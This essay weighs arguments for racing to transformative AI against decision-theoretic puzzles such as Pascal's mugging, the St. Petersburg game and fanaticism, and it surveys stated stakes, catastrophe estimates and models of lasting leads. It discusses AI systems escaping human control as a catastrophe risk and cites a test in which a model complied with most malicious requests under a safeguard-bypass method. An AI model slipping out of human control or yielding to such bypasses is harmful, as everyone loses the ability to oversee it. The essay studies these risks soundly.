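# Fanaticism and Unbounded Payoffs in Arguments for Racing to Transformative AI

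## What is the argument for racing, and when is it fanatical?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many executives and officials describe the effort as a race. Writers on the subject often refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, or to superintelligence, which would be far better. Racing here means going faster with less safety work, and restraint means accepting delay to lower the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, which would harm both the winner and the loser of the race.

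The case for accepting such a risk rests on the size of the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's version of this argument, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have argued for more than three centuries about bets in which one enormous payoff outweighs everything else.

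### The racing argument

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Whoever builds transformative AI first gains an enormous prize.
2. Coming second is ruinous.
3. Racing raises the chance of being first.
4. The better chance at the prize is worth more than the added risk of catastrophe.

Therefore an actor that looks after its own interests should race.

Steps 1 and 2 together describe a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to succeed gets nearly the whole prize and the others get almost nothing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an economic model of the race, assumes such a contest and sets the runner-up's payoff at roughly zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute four assumptions to its proponents: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while rivals do not gives a "decisive strategic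 advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world; a nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is racing or soon will be. Without the last assumption there is no hurry. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it holds for China, which in their view does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The usual argument for racing is that if the United States stops while China continues, the United States falls behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents this argument and then disputes it. The argument appeals to self-interest, and a moral version would also need the claim that one side's victory is better for the world as a whole.

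Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also present the argument as a game between two rivals. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, that one gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), although both do better if neither races than if both do. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. In this form, the argument doesn't require an enormous prize and would apply equally to two shops deciding whether to open on Sundays.

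This gets more complicated if racing adds to the chance of a disaster that strikes both sides. Each cell of the table then holds a gamble, and ranking gambles requires considering how likely the outcomes are and how much each one matters. Some proponents reply that the added risk is small. Researchers may need to study powerful systems to learn how to make them safe, in which case slowing down also slows the safety work. But a proponent who grants that racing adds real risk has to defend step 4, which requires a rule for trading off probabilities against payoffs.

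### Expected value and utility

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson give the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50, and refusing it has an expected value of zero, so someone who values every dollar equally should take it.

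If a coin bet wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails, it is worth taking as long as the chance of heads is above 1 in 11. With a $1 million prize, the chance can fall to about one in a million. For any chance above zero, some prize is big enough to make the bet worth taking. People who answer worries about the risks of racing by pointing to the stakes are relying on this trade-off between the chance of winning and the size of the prize.

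However, most people value their millionth dollar less than their first. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing the value of an outcome with its utility, a number that represents how much an agent prefers it. The agent then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Wilkinson (2022) points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that utility can be any increasing function of value, so extra value may add less and less utility, and utility may even approach a ceiling.

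The ceiling makes a great difference. Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of a larger sum, and nothing otherwise. Here is how large the sum must be, under three utility functions, for the gamble to be the better choice.

| Utility of x dollars | Utility of the sure $100 | Prize that makes the gamble better |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | anything over $100 million |
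| √x | 10 | anything over $100 trillion |
| x ÷ (x + 1,000) | about 0.09 | none |

The top two functions are unbounded, meaning they rise without limit. The square root has diminishing returns, but these only increase the prize needed to make the gamble worth taking. The bottom function never reaches 1, so a one-in-a-million chance of any fortune has an expected utility below 0.000001. Bounded utility limits both losses and gains, so there is a limit to how much better or worse one outcome can be than another, however large the outcomes are.

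### Three puzzles about large payoffs

Pascal's wager is the oldest of the three. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, held that reason cannot settle whether God exists but that people must bet on it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the modern formulation, which assumes that betting on God brings infinite utility if God exists and that every other outcome has finite utility. It also assumes that a rational person gives God's existence a probability above zero and maximizes expected utility. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a rational person bets on God even if the probability is one in a billion. Hájek and Jackson add that the reward need not be infinite. Pascal's audience is finite, so someone in it assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward will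 persuade even that person.

The St. Petersburg game comes from a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the standard version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, then ⅛ × $8), so the total grows without limit. A player who maximizes expected value should therefore give up any finite sum to play once, even though the game pays $4 or less three times in four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that no single prize is infinite. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer tried to resolve the puzzle by arguing that twenty million coins are of no more use to a sensible person than ten million. Diminishing returns on money solve the original puzzle, but anyone can restore it by paying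 the prizes in units of utility. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that utility must be bounded.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a short dialogue based on a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named two years earlier. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal replies that the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness, and Pascal agrees to put the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's utility function is unbounded, so the offer is worth an expected 100 happy days to him, while the wallet is worth one, and he hands it over. His first reply was a good defense, but he gave it up when he agreed to a probability that stayed the same however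 much the mugger promised.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the pattern in these cases fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the payoff is large enough. The term doesn't imply zealotry. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

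Fanaticism takes the probability and the sure good as given, then lets the prize be as large as necessary to outweigh the sure good. A fanatic therefore need not think that any particular prize, such as world leadership in AI, is large enough to justify a particular gamble. Fanaticism also has a negative counterpart, on which a tiny probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome outweighs any sure benefit.

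Wilkinson illustrates fanaticism with a donor who has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The donor is certain that the first would use it to prevent a death from malaria. The second does speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Maximizing expected value favors the research even if the chance is 1 in 10^100, provided the value of a world keeps rising with the number of good lives in it. A bounded utility function can avoid this conclusion, as can small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Both approaches have their own problems, however. Wilkinson finds fanaticism as counterintuitive as most people do, but he defends it because he thinks those problems are worse.

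### What kind of bet is the race?

People who call the racing argument "Pascalian" may have any of three different bets in mind.

Most of the public debate about AI concerns high stakes at sizable probabilities, which make for an ordinary, if frightening, gamble. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that fear of falling behind could lead officials "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". A person can accept such a gamble without being fanatical, even if their utility is bounded. Under the bounded function in the table above, a 10% chance of $1 million has an expected utility of 0.0999, more than the 0.0909 of a sure $100. At 9% the sure $100 is better. Bounded utility therefore allows a good deal of risk-taking, but increasing the prize cannot keep a gamble attractive at ever smaller odds.

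In Pascal's mugging, the stakes are finite but unlimited and the probabilities are tiny, and whether to act on them does depend on whether fanaticism is right. Arguments for racing can take this form even when the chance of winning the race is substantial, because the probability that matters to a decision is the difference the decision makes. A country may have an even chance of winning, while one company's choice to skip a week of safety tests shifts that chance by one part in a hundred thousand. If the company defends its choice by multiplying that shift by the value of the whole future, it is reasoning as Pascal does when he gives the mugger his wallet.

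Infinite stakes are different because probability stops mattering altogether. On the usual arithmetic, a 10% chance of an infinite reward has the same expected utility as a 90% chance. Talk about the race sometimes comes close to treating the stakes as infinite. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of such talk, sums up the logic as "win the race or lose everything". Tan writes that when actors see the loss from coming second as infinite, they rationally dismantle safety guardrails to gain speed. Taken literally, an infinite loss would justify any amount of risk for any gain in speed. If pressed, most people who talk this way would presumably settle for a very large finite number, whose size is then open to argument.

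One step in Tan's reasoning is not fanatical, although it looks so. Tan argues that nations will rationally choose even a low probability of safely controlling a hastily deployed AGI, because the runner-up's probability of control is zero. If second place really is worth nothing, this is right, and an agent with bounded utility would agree, because a small chance of something good is better than none. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on step 2 of the racing argument. If life in a world led by the rival would instead be poor but tolerable, the slim chance has to outweigh a sure good. Someone who would keep racing however slim the chance, because the value of victory would be vast enough to make up for it, is a fanatic in the philosophers' sense.

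### The mirror image

The reasoning that a large enough prize justifies any risk also implies that a large enough loss forbids any risk, and extinction is about as large a loss as anyone can name. Leben sets out this argument in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*. On this argument, a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, and there is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity, which would be an infinite loss, so nobody should build the technology. The chance must be plausible in order to exclude fears like that of a German chemist who sued CERN, the European physics laboratory, in case its new collider made a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

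Without some such threshold, arguments for caution can become as Pascalian as arguments for racing. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a variation on Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger in a pub wants a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger has no magical powers, so he appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action affects the future of humanity.

Leben himself favors building advanced AI. He points out that humanity might also die out without it, through some threat that only a superintelligence could have averted. If that is also plausible, both building and not building risk an infinite loss. Leben holds that these losses cancel out, so the finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, decide the question.

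The possible losses don't simply cancel. If either option could lead to an infinite loss, both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and adding a cure for every disease still leaves minus infinity. The options therefore tie, and Leben needs a further rule for finite benefits to break the tie. Worse, a 1% chance of extinction counts the same as a 90% chance. If the losses are huge but finite, they cancel only when the two chances of extinction are equal. Otherwise the safer option is better by more than any ordinary benefit could offset, and we have to estimate both probabilities to know which option is safer.

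## What do companies and governments say is at stake?

In essays, testimony and strategy papers, companies and governments describe what winning the race would bring, what harm a rival's victory would do, and why the technology would be safer in their own hands. They rarely give probabilities for these outcomes. The three claims are separate, since someone can believe that the prize is enormous and still think that second place would be bearable.

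### The gain from winning

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described two possible futures in its paper *2028* (May 2026). In the one it considers good, the United States and its allies have a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers by 2028, which the company calls "enormously advantageous". American AI underpins the world economy and Washington has leverage over Beijing. When an American laboratory makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

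Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power for any nation. He compares a nation with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In an earlier essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its social and political systems were ready.

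American officials and company leaders describe the stakes in similar terms. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in its 2024 report. On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that the country that leads in AI "will shape the 21st-century global order" (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

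All of these prizes are finite, even the power to shape a century. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line. It expects an ongoing contest for advantage, which departs from the winner-take-all picture. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call such a contest a race, because a race needs a definite goal (countries trying to grow their GDP are not in a "GDP race") and the losers of an open-ended contest may catch up.

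### The loss if a rival wins

Descriptions of defeat tend to go further. Amodei fears "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression". Anthropic says this could happen because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

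Andreessen ranks a Chinese victory as a greater risk than anything else AI might do. If he is right, a government should accept a good deal of other danger to prevent it. If repression would also be permanent, the loss grows with the length of the future, so a long enough future could justify almost any risk for someone with unbounded utility.

Anthropic's own losing scenario is much milder than this. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones in 2028, but China puts its models to use faster. Its military hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, cheap Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries, and the Chinese government can automate repression at home more easily. An American official would have good reason to dread all this, but the United States is still rich, armed and slightly ahead in technology. The winner-take-all models assume that the runner-up gets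 a payoff of zero, which doesn't fit this scenario.

Executives often have a narrower loss in mind. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In a September 2025 interview, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was higher on the other side. Both were talking about capital spending. A company that builds too many data centers can lose only its shareholders' money, so the comparison leaves out any harm to the rest of the world. It may be sound business advice without helping us decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

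### "Better us than them"

A third kind of claim is about who wins, which could matter even if the payoff were modest. Anthropic holds that the political system in which developers build the best AI will shape the rules for its use, and that democratically elected governments should have that responsibility. It also makes an argument about safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

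That is a large difference, but it concerns misuse by people and has little bearing on whether developers in either country could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves. If neither could, everyone would suffer the same catastrophe whichever country won, even if the loser had been careful.

A better safety argument is that a lead gives developers time. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies to release models sooner and to make governments reluctant to regulate. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the American government wants to use its lead for safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also point out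 that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Amodei shares some of that worry, writing that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

How far "better us than them" can justify a risk depends on how bad a rival's safe victory would be compared with catastrophe, which formal models of the race treat explicitly. The interests of whoever makes the claim also matter. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and asks for tighter export controls on the chips those laboratories need. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying for the race narrative comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats. An interested party can still be right about the stakes, but its claims need outside support.

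### What Chinese leaders say

The American case assumes that China wants the same prize. Chhabra's main evidence is an April 2025 speech by Xi Jinping to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. Xi spoke of a shortage of "basic theory and key core technologies" and urged officials to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra takes this as a commitment to catch up with and surpass the United States.

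The quoted words show that Xi wants China to lead in AI, but they don't mention superintelligence or a decisive advantage over other countries. A leader who wanted strong domestic chipmakers and better factories could have said the same things. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

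Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* mentions that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this example to argue against a pause. A company's roadmap is weaker evidence than a state program would be, though a government could adopt it quickly.

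### How likely is catastrophe?

Anthropic's paper gives no probability for either of its scenarios, and the other statements are no more specific. Most estimates of the danger come from surveys of researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI experts in 2023. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, the median forecast for human extinction is usually around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction or permanent loss of control. In an earlier survey, the estimated combined chance of "bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes was 31%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses 15% as the risk of catastrophe when countries race.

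The "bad" outcomes in these figures include many that fall short of catastrophe, and the 15% is a modeling choice somewhere between the survey results. The main survey is three years old. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect this within a decade. Forecasters who expect powerful AI sooner may think there is less time to make it safe. But AI researchers have no track record in predicting extinction, and people who chose to work on AI may be unusually impressed by it.

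Leaders of the companies give estimates in the same range or higher. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When asked in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He didn't define the phrase, so the figure may include outcomes short of catastrophe. But he is building the technology himself, so he has little reason to want to scare customers away.

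### Are these odds Pascalian?

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. A 5% chance is 500 trillion times larger. People buy insurance and cancel surgery because of risks smaller than 5%, and no sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities is anywhere near that high. Even someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore take a 5% risk seriously.

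A skeptic can answer that the 5% is itself a fantasy. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and that this didn't make them improbable. Getting the probability down to Pascalian size also takes a lot of confidence. Someone who is 90% sure that the whole worry is confused, and who otherwise puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, still has an overall estimate of 1%. To reach one in a billion this way, they would have to be almost certain that the worry is confused. A 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

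The United States has the leading laboratories and most of the advanced chips, so its government can reasonably expect a good chance of winning the race to transformative AI. For a superpower, the race is therefore an ordinary gamble, and people disagree about how likely each outcome is and how much it matters.

When many actors are racing, any one of them may have little effect on the overall risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a single company that withdrew might lower it only to 14.9%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction would still mean eight million fewer expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive. A change of one in a thousand is also well within the range that people normally take seriously, since they fasten their seat belts for short drives on which the chance of dying is far below one in a million.

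Many decisions barely change the odds. Skipping a week of safety tests might raise a company's chance of causing a catastrophe by one in a million and its chance of winning the race by one in 100,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility would make the same choice if those increases were one in a hundred and one in ten, because both would have grown by the same factor. The reasoning becomes Pascalian only when a tiny change in probability has to outweigh something that hasn't shrunk with it, such as certain harm to users or staff. This applies to safety campaigners as much as to executives.

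Ignoring small changes in probability doesn't obviously help the case for speed. A company that rounds its own contribution to catastrophe down to zero should presumably do the same with its contribution to national victory, which leaves only commercial reasons to hurry. Rounding also hides the combined risk when many actors do it. If a hundred companies and agencies each add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk and ignore it, together they add ten points.

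Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a version of the argument in which joining the race adds only slightly to the risk of catastrophe but greatly reduces the rival's chance of a decisive advantage. The added risk is small because, if the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever one does. This is the most serious form of the argument from small contributions, and it isn't Pascalian, because the benefit it claims is large and fairly probable.

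The case for racing depends on whether the rival would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no rival is. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race too, partly by convincing it that restraint on both sides is impossible. The risk added by racing therefore includes the effects of the rival's response, and could be much larger than it appears if the rival's behavior is assumed to be fixed. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, that response could account for most of the danger.

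### Would the winner keep its lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that coming first would be decisive. AI may improve so gradually that no single step lets its owner dominate everyone one step behind, although the usual argument for racing assumes that such a step exists. If AI capability were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Military strength also requires large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build however good the designs are.

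Big leads may be hard to get. Followers can train their models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation, or steal the better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A state that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

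Nuclear weapons set a further limit, since a country that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and the American research organization RAND, collects essays by specialists on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance. Fearon, one of the contributors, expects that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others, according to Rendall and colleagues, worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a leakproof missile defense. Nobody can test in advance whether AI could do this, but leaders may act on the fear that it could. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that the expectation of an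 overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives a dangerous all-out race.

Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the scores in their two-player game. Racing alone now earns 3 instead of 4, the same as when neither side races, and racing together earns 1 instead of 2. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing still never does worse than restraint, since it earns the same if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

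### How far behind are the followers?

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives some idea of how quickly followers catch up. Chinese laboratories often release their models in this form. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of capabilities. The gap in index points was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

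Other measurements suggest that the followers are further behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Part of the apparent catching up may come from training toward well-known tests. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual lag at 6 to 18 months and describes it as remarkable that laboratories with far smaller budgets have kept the lag so stable.

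A lag of about four months is hard to reconcile with the idea that a leader soon becomes impossible to catch. But it is an imperfect measure of the contest between countries, because it compares open models with the closed models that the public can use. The leading laboratories also have models that they don't release widely. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, only to selected partners. Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models closed. Anthropic attributes much of the closeness to smuggled chips and distillation. If that is right, tighter enforcement would widen the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

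### When a short lead could last

A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI takes over AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that software improvements currently have about the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power every six months. They think full automation of AI research could make this three to six times faster, so that each doubling takes one or two months. At today's pace, a three-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times the follower's effective computing power. At one doubling a month, the same lead gives it eight times the follower's. The leader might use this advantage before the follower catches up.

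Anthropic makes a similar argument about hardware. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and this process speeds up as AI models do more of the research. An advantage in chips could therefore grow into a lasting lead in AI.

RAND has studied when such feedback would make a lead permanent. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modeled two economies, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, after which its initial advantage fades. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the next 20 years with randomly chosen assumptions about how strongly each advantage strengthens the others. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

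| Head start | If investment adjusts quickly | If investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up completely. In the rest, the gap persisted or grew but stayed below a factor of 100. It was often small, and on average the leader ended up about 30% richer.

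These percentages are shares of simulated runs, not forecasts, and they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the assumptions. The most important assumption is whether a lead in AI quality feeds its own growth, as it would if better AI produced still better AI. It did in 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap. But Sytsma drew the growth rate of the quality gap evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5 a year, so it was positive in about five out of eight runs by assumption. Someone who thinks such feedback unlikely would get far fewer extreme outcomes from the same model.

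In Sytsma's model, a short head start can be enough to create a huge economic gap if AI progress is self-reinforcing, and waiting to respond then makes the gap harder to prevent. Sytsma also simulated denying the leader chips and slowing its growth once its income reached five times the follower's. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12% of the runs with self-reinforcing AI progress, compared with 93% of the runs without it. This gives some support to those who say that a country must not fall behind. But the extreme gap took about ten years to appear on average in the self-reinforcing runs, and Sytsma stresses that a huge economic advantage doesn't by itself let one country coerce another.

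Sytsma's simulations also assume that AGI works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a country has a decisive advantage only while people there control the AI that provides it. Rapid progress, with AI systems designing their successors, leaves less time to check each system and makes losing control more likely. Proponents who rely on such progress to argue that three months could be decisive must therefore also accept a higher chance of catastrophe, and the surveys' figures of 5% or 15% may be too low.

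## Can a large enough payoff outweigh any small probability?

A government that faces a 5% risk of catastrophe needs some rule for weighing probabilities against payoffs, even if it has no opinion about one-in-a-trillion chances. The rules philosophers have proposed for tiny chances also apply to larger ones. Most of their debate concerns moral choices, such as how many lives to try to save and at what odds. Wilkinson and Zachary Goodsell defend fanaticism, Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton defend ignoring small probabilities, and Jeffrey Sanford Russell has given strong arguments on both sides.

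### From a sure thing to a long shot

Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that anyone should maximize expected value. His simplest argument starts with the certainty of saving one stranger's life. Someone offers to swap this for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives, which looks like an excellent trade. The next offer lowers the chance by another millionth of itself and raises the number of lives to 10 to the power of 10 billion. Later offers continue in the same way. The chance of saving anybody is about 37% after a million swaps and below one in a million after 14 million, and enough swaps will take it below any probability above zero.

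Suppose every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Then the long shot at the end is better than the life saved for certain, as fanatics believe. The argument relies only on transitivity and the principle that a big enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight loss of probability. Wilkinson admits that a critic may find it easier to give up this principle than to follow it.

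Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a similar story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of working by 0.999. After 693 trades, the ticket has about an even chance of working. The person makes 50,000 trades, ends up with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

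Any theory of how good gambles are must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory implies that one should make every trade in this story (recklessness is nearly the same thing as fanaticism). A timid theory implies that one should refuse one of the trades, although it offers ten times as many years for a thousandth less chance. A non-transitive theory implies that every trade is an improvement but that the last ticket is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept. They say little about giving up transitivity, although they think it reasonable for the paradox to make people more confident in that option. The usual worry about non-transitive preferences is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the fees.

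### The case for taking the long shot

Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern what people who reject fanaticism have to say about other choices. One of them, which he calls the Egyptology objection, is that under many alternatives to fanaticism, which of two policies is better today depends partly on what happened in ancient Egypt. It shouldn't, because nothing we do can change what happened there.

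In this example, x in the bounded utility function x ÷ (x + 1,000) is the number of good lives the world ever contains. In an otherwise empty world, 100 extra lives for certain are better than a 9% chance of a million extra lives, with an expected utility of 0.091 against 0.090. But if 1,000 good lives took place long ago, they count towards the total under both options, and the gamble becomes better, by 0.545 to 0.524. A person who reasons in this way may therefore need to find out how many good lives there were in ancient times before choosing a health policy, even though the policy cannot affect those lives.

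Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about past value can change how two options rank, even for someone who rejects fanaticism and insists that a known amount of past value never does. He relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Few decision theorists reject this principle. If our uncertainty about past value follows certain probability distributions, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure thing.

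This leads to what Wilkinson calls the Indology objection, after the study of ancient India. Archaeologists still have much to learn about the Indus Valley civilization. A person who rejects fanaticism might have to choose the long shot now, while knowing that they would refuse it once they learned how good life in the Indus Valley was, no matter what they learned. That looks irrational. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible alternatives to it, and that others raise problems that fanatics face too.

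Another argument for fanaticism assumes that only individuals' prospects matter. Suppose that 1,000 strangers are in danger. One plan will save exactly one of them, chosen by lottery. Another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. Each stranger has the same chance of survival under both plans, so on this assumption the plans are equally good. The same reasoning applies to a million strangers and a 1-in-a-million chance, or to any larger number, so saving one person for certain is no better than an arbitrarily small chance of saving enough people.

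In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers an argument of this kind the most compelling one for fanaticism, but rejects it. He imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years and that humanity can build only one of two escape ships. One works only if the universe is full of other civilizations, and the other only if we are alone. The two possibilities are equally likely, so everyone has the same chance of surviving with either ship. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the ship that works if we are alone, because this reduces the chance that nobody will be left in the universe.

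If he is right, it matters whether losses would all happen together, as they would in an extinction. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) also gives a technical reason for doubt. It explores a conflict in infinite cases between the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall and the principle that what is sure to turn out better is better.

### The case against

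The most common objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson answers that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their reaction to one chance in a trillion is weak evidence against fanaticism. But this is also a reason to distrust the judgment of anyone who feels unworried by a 1% or 2% risk from AI.

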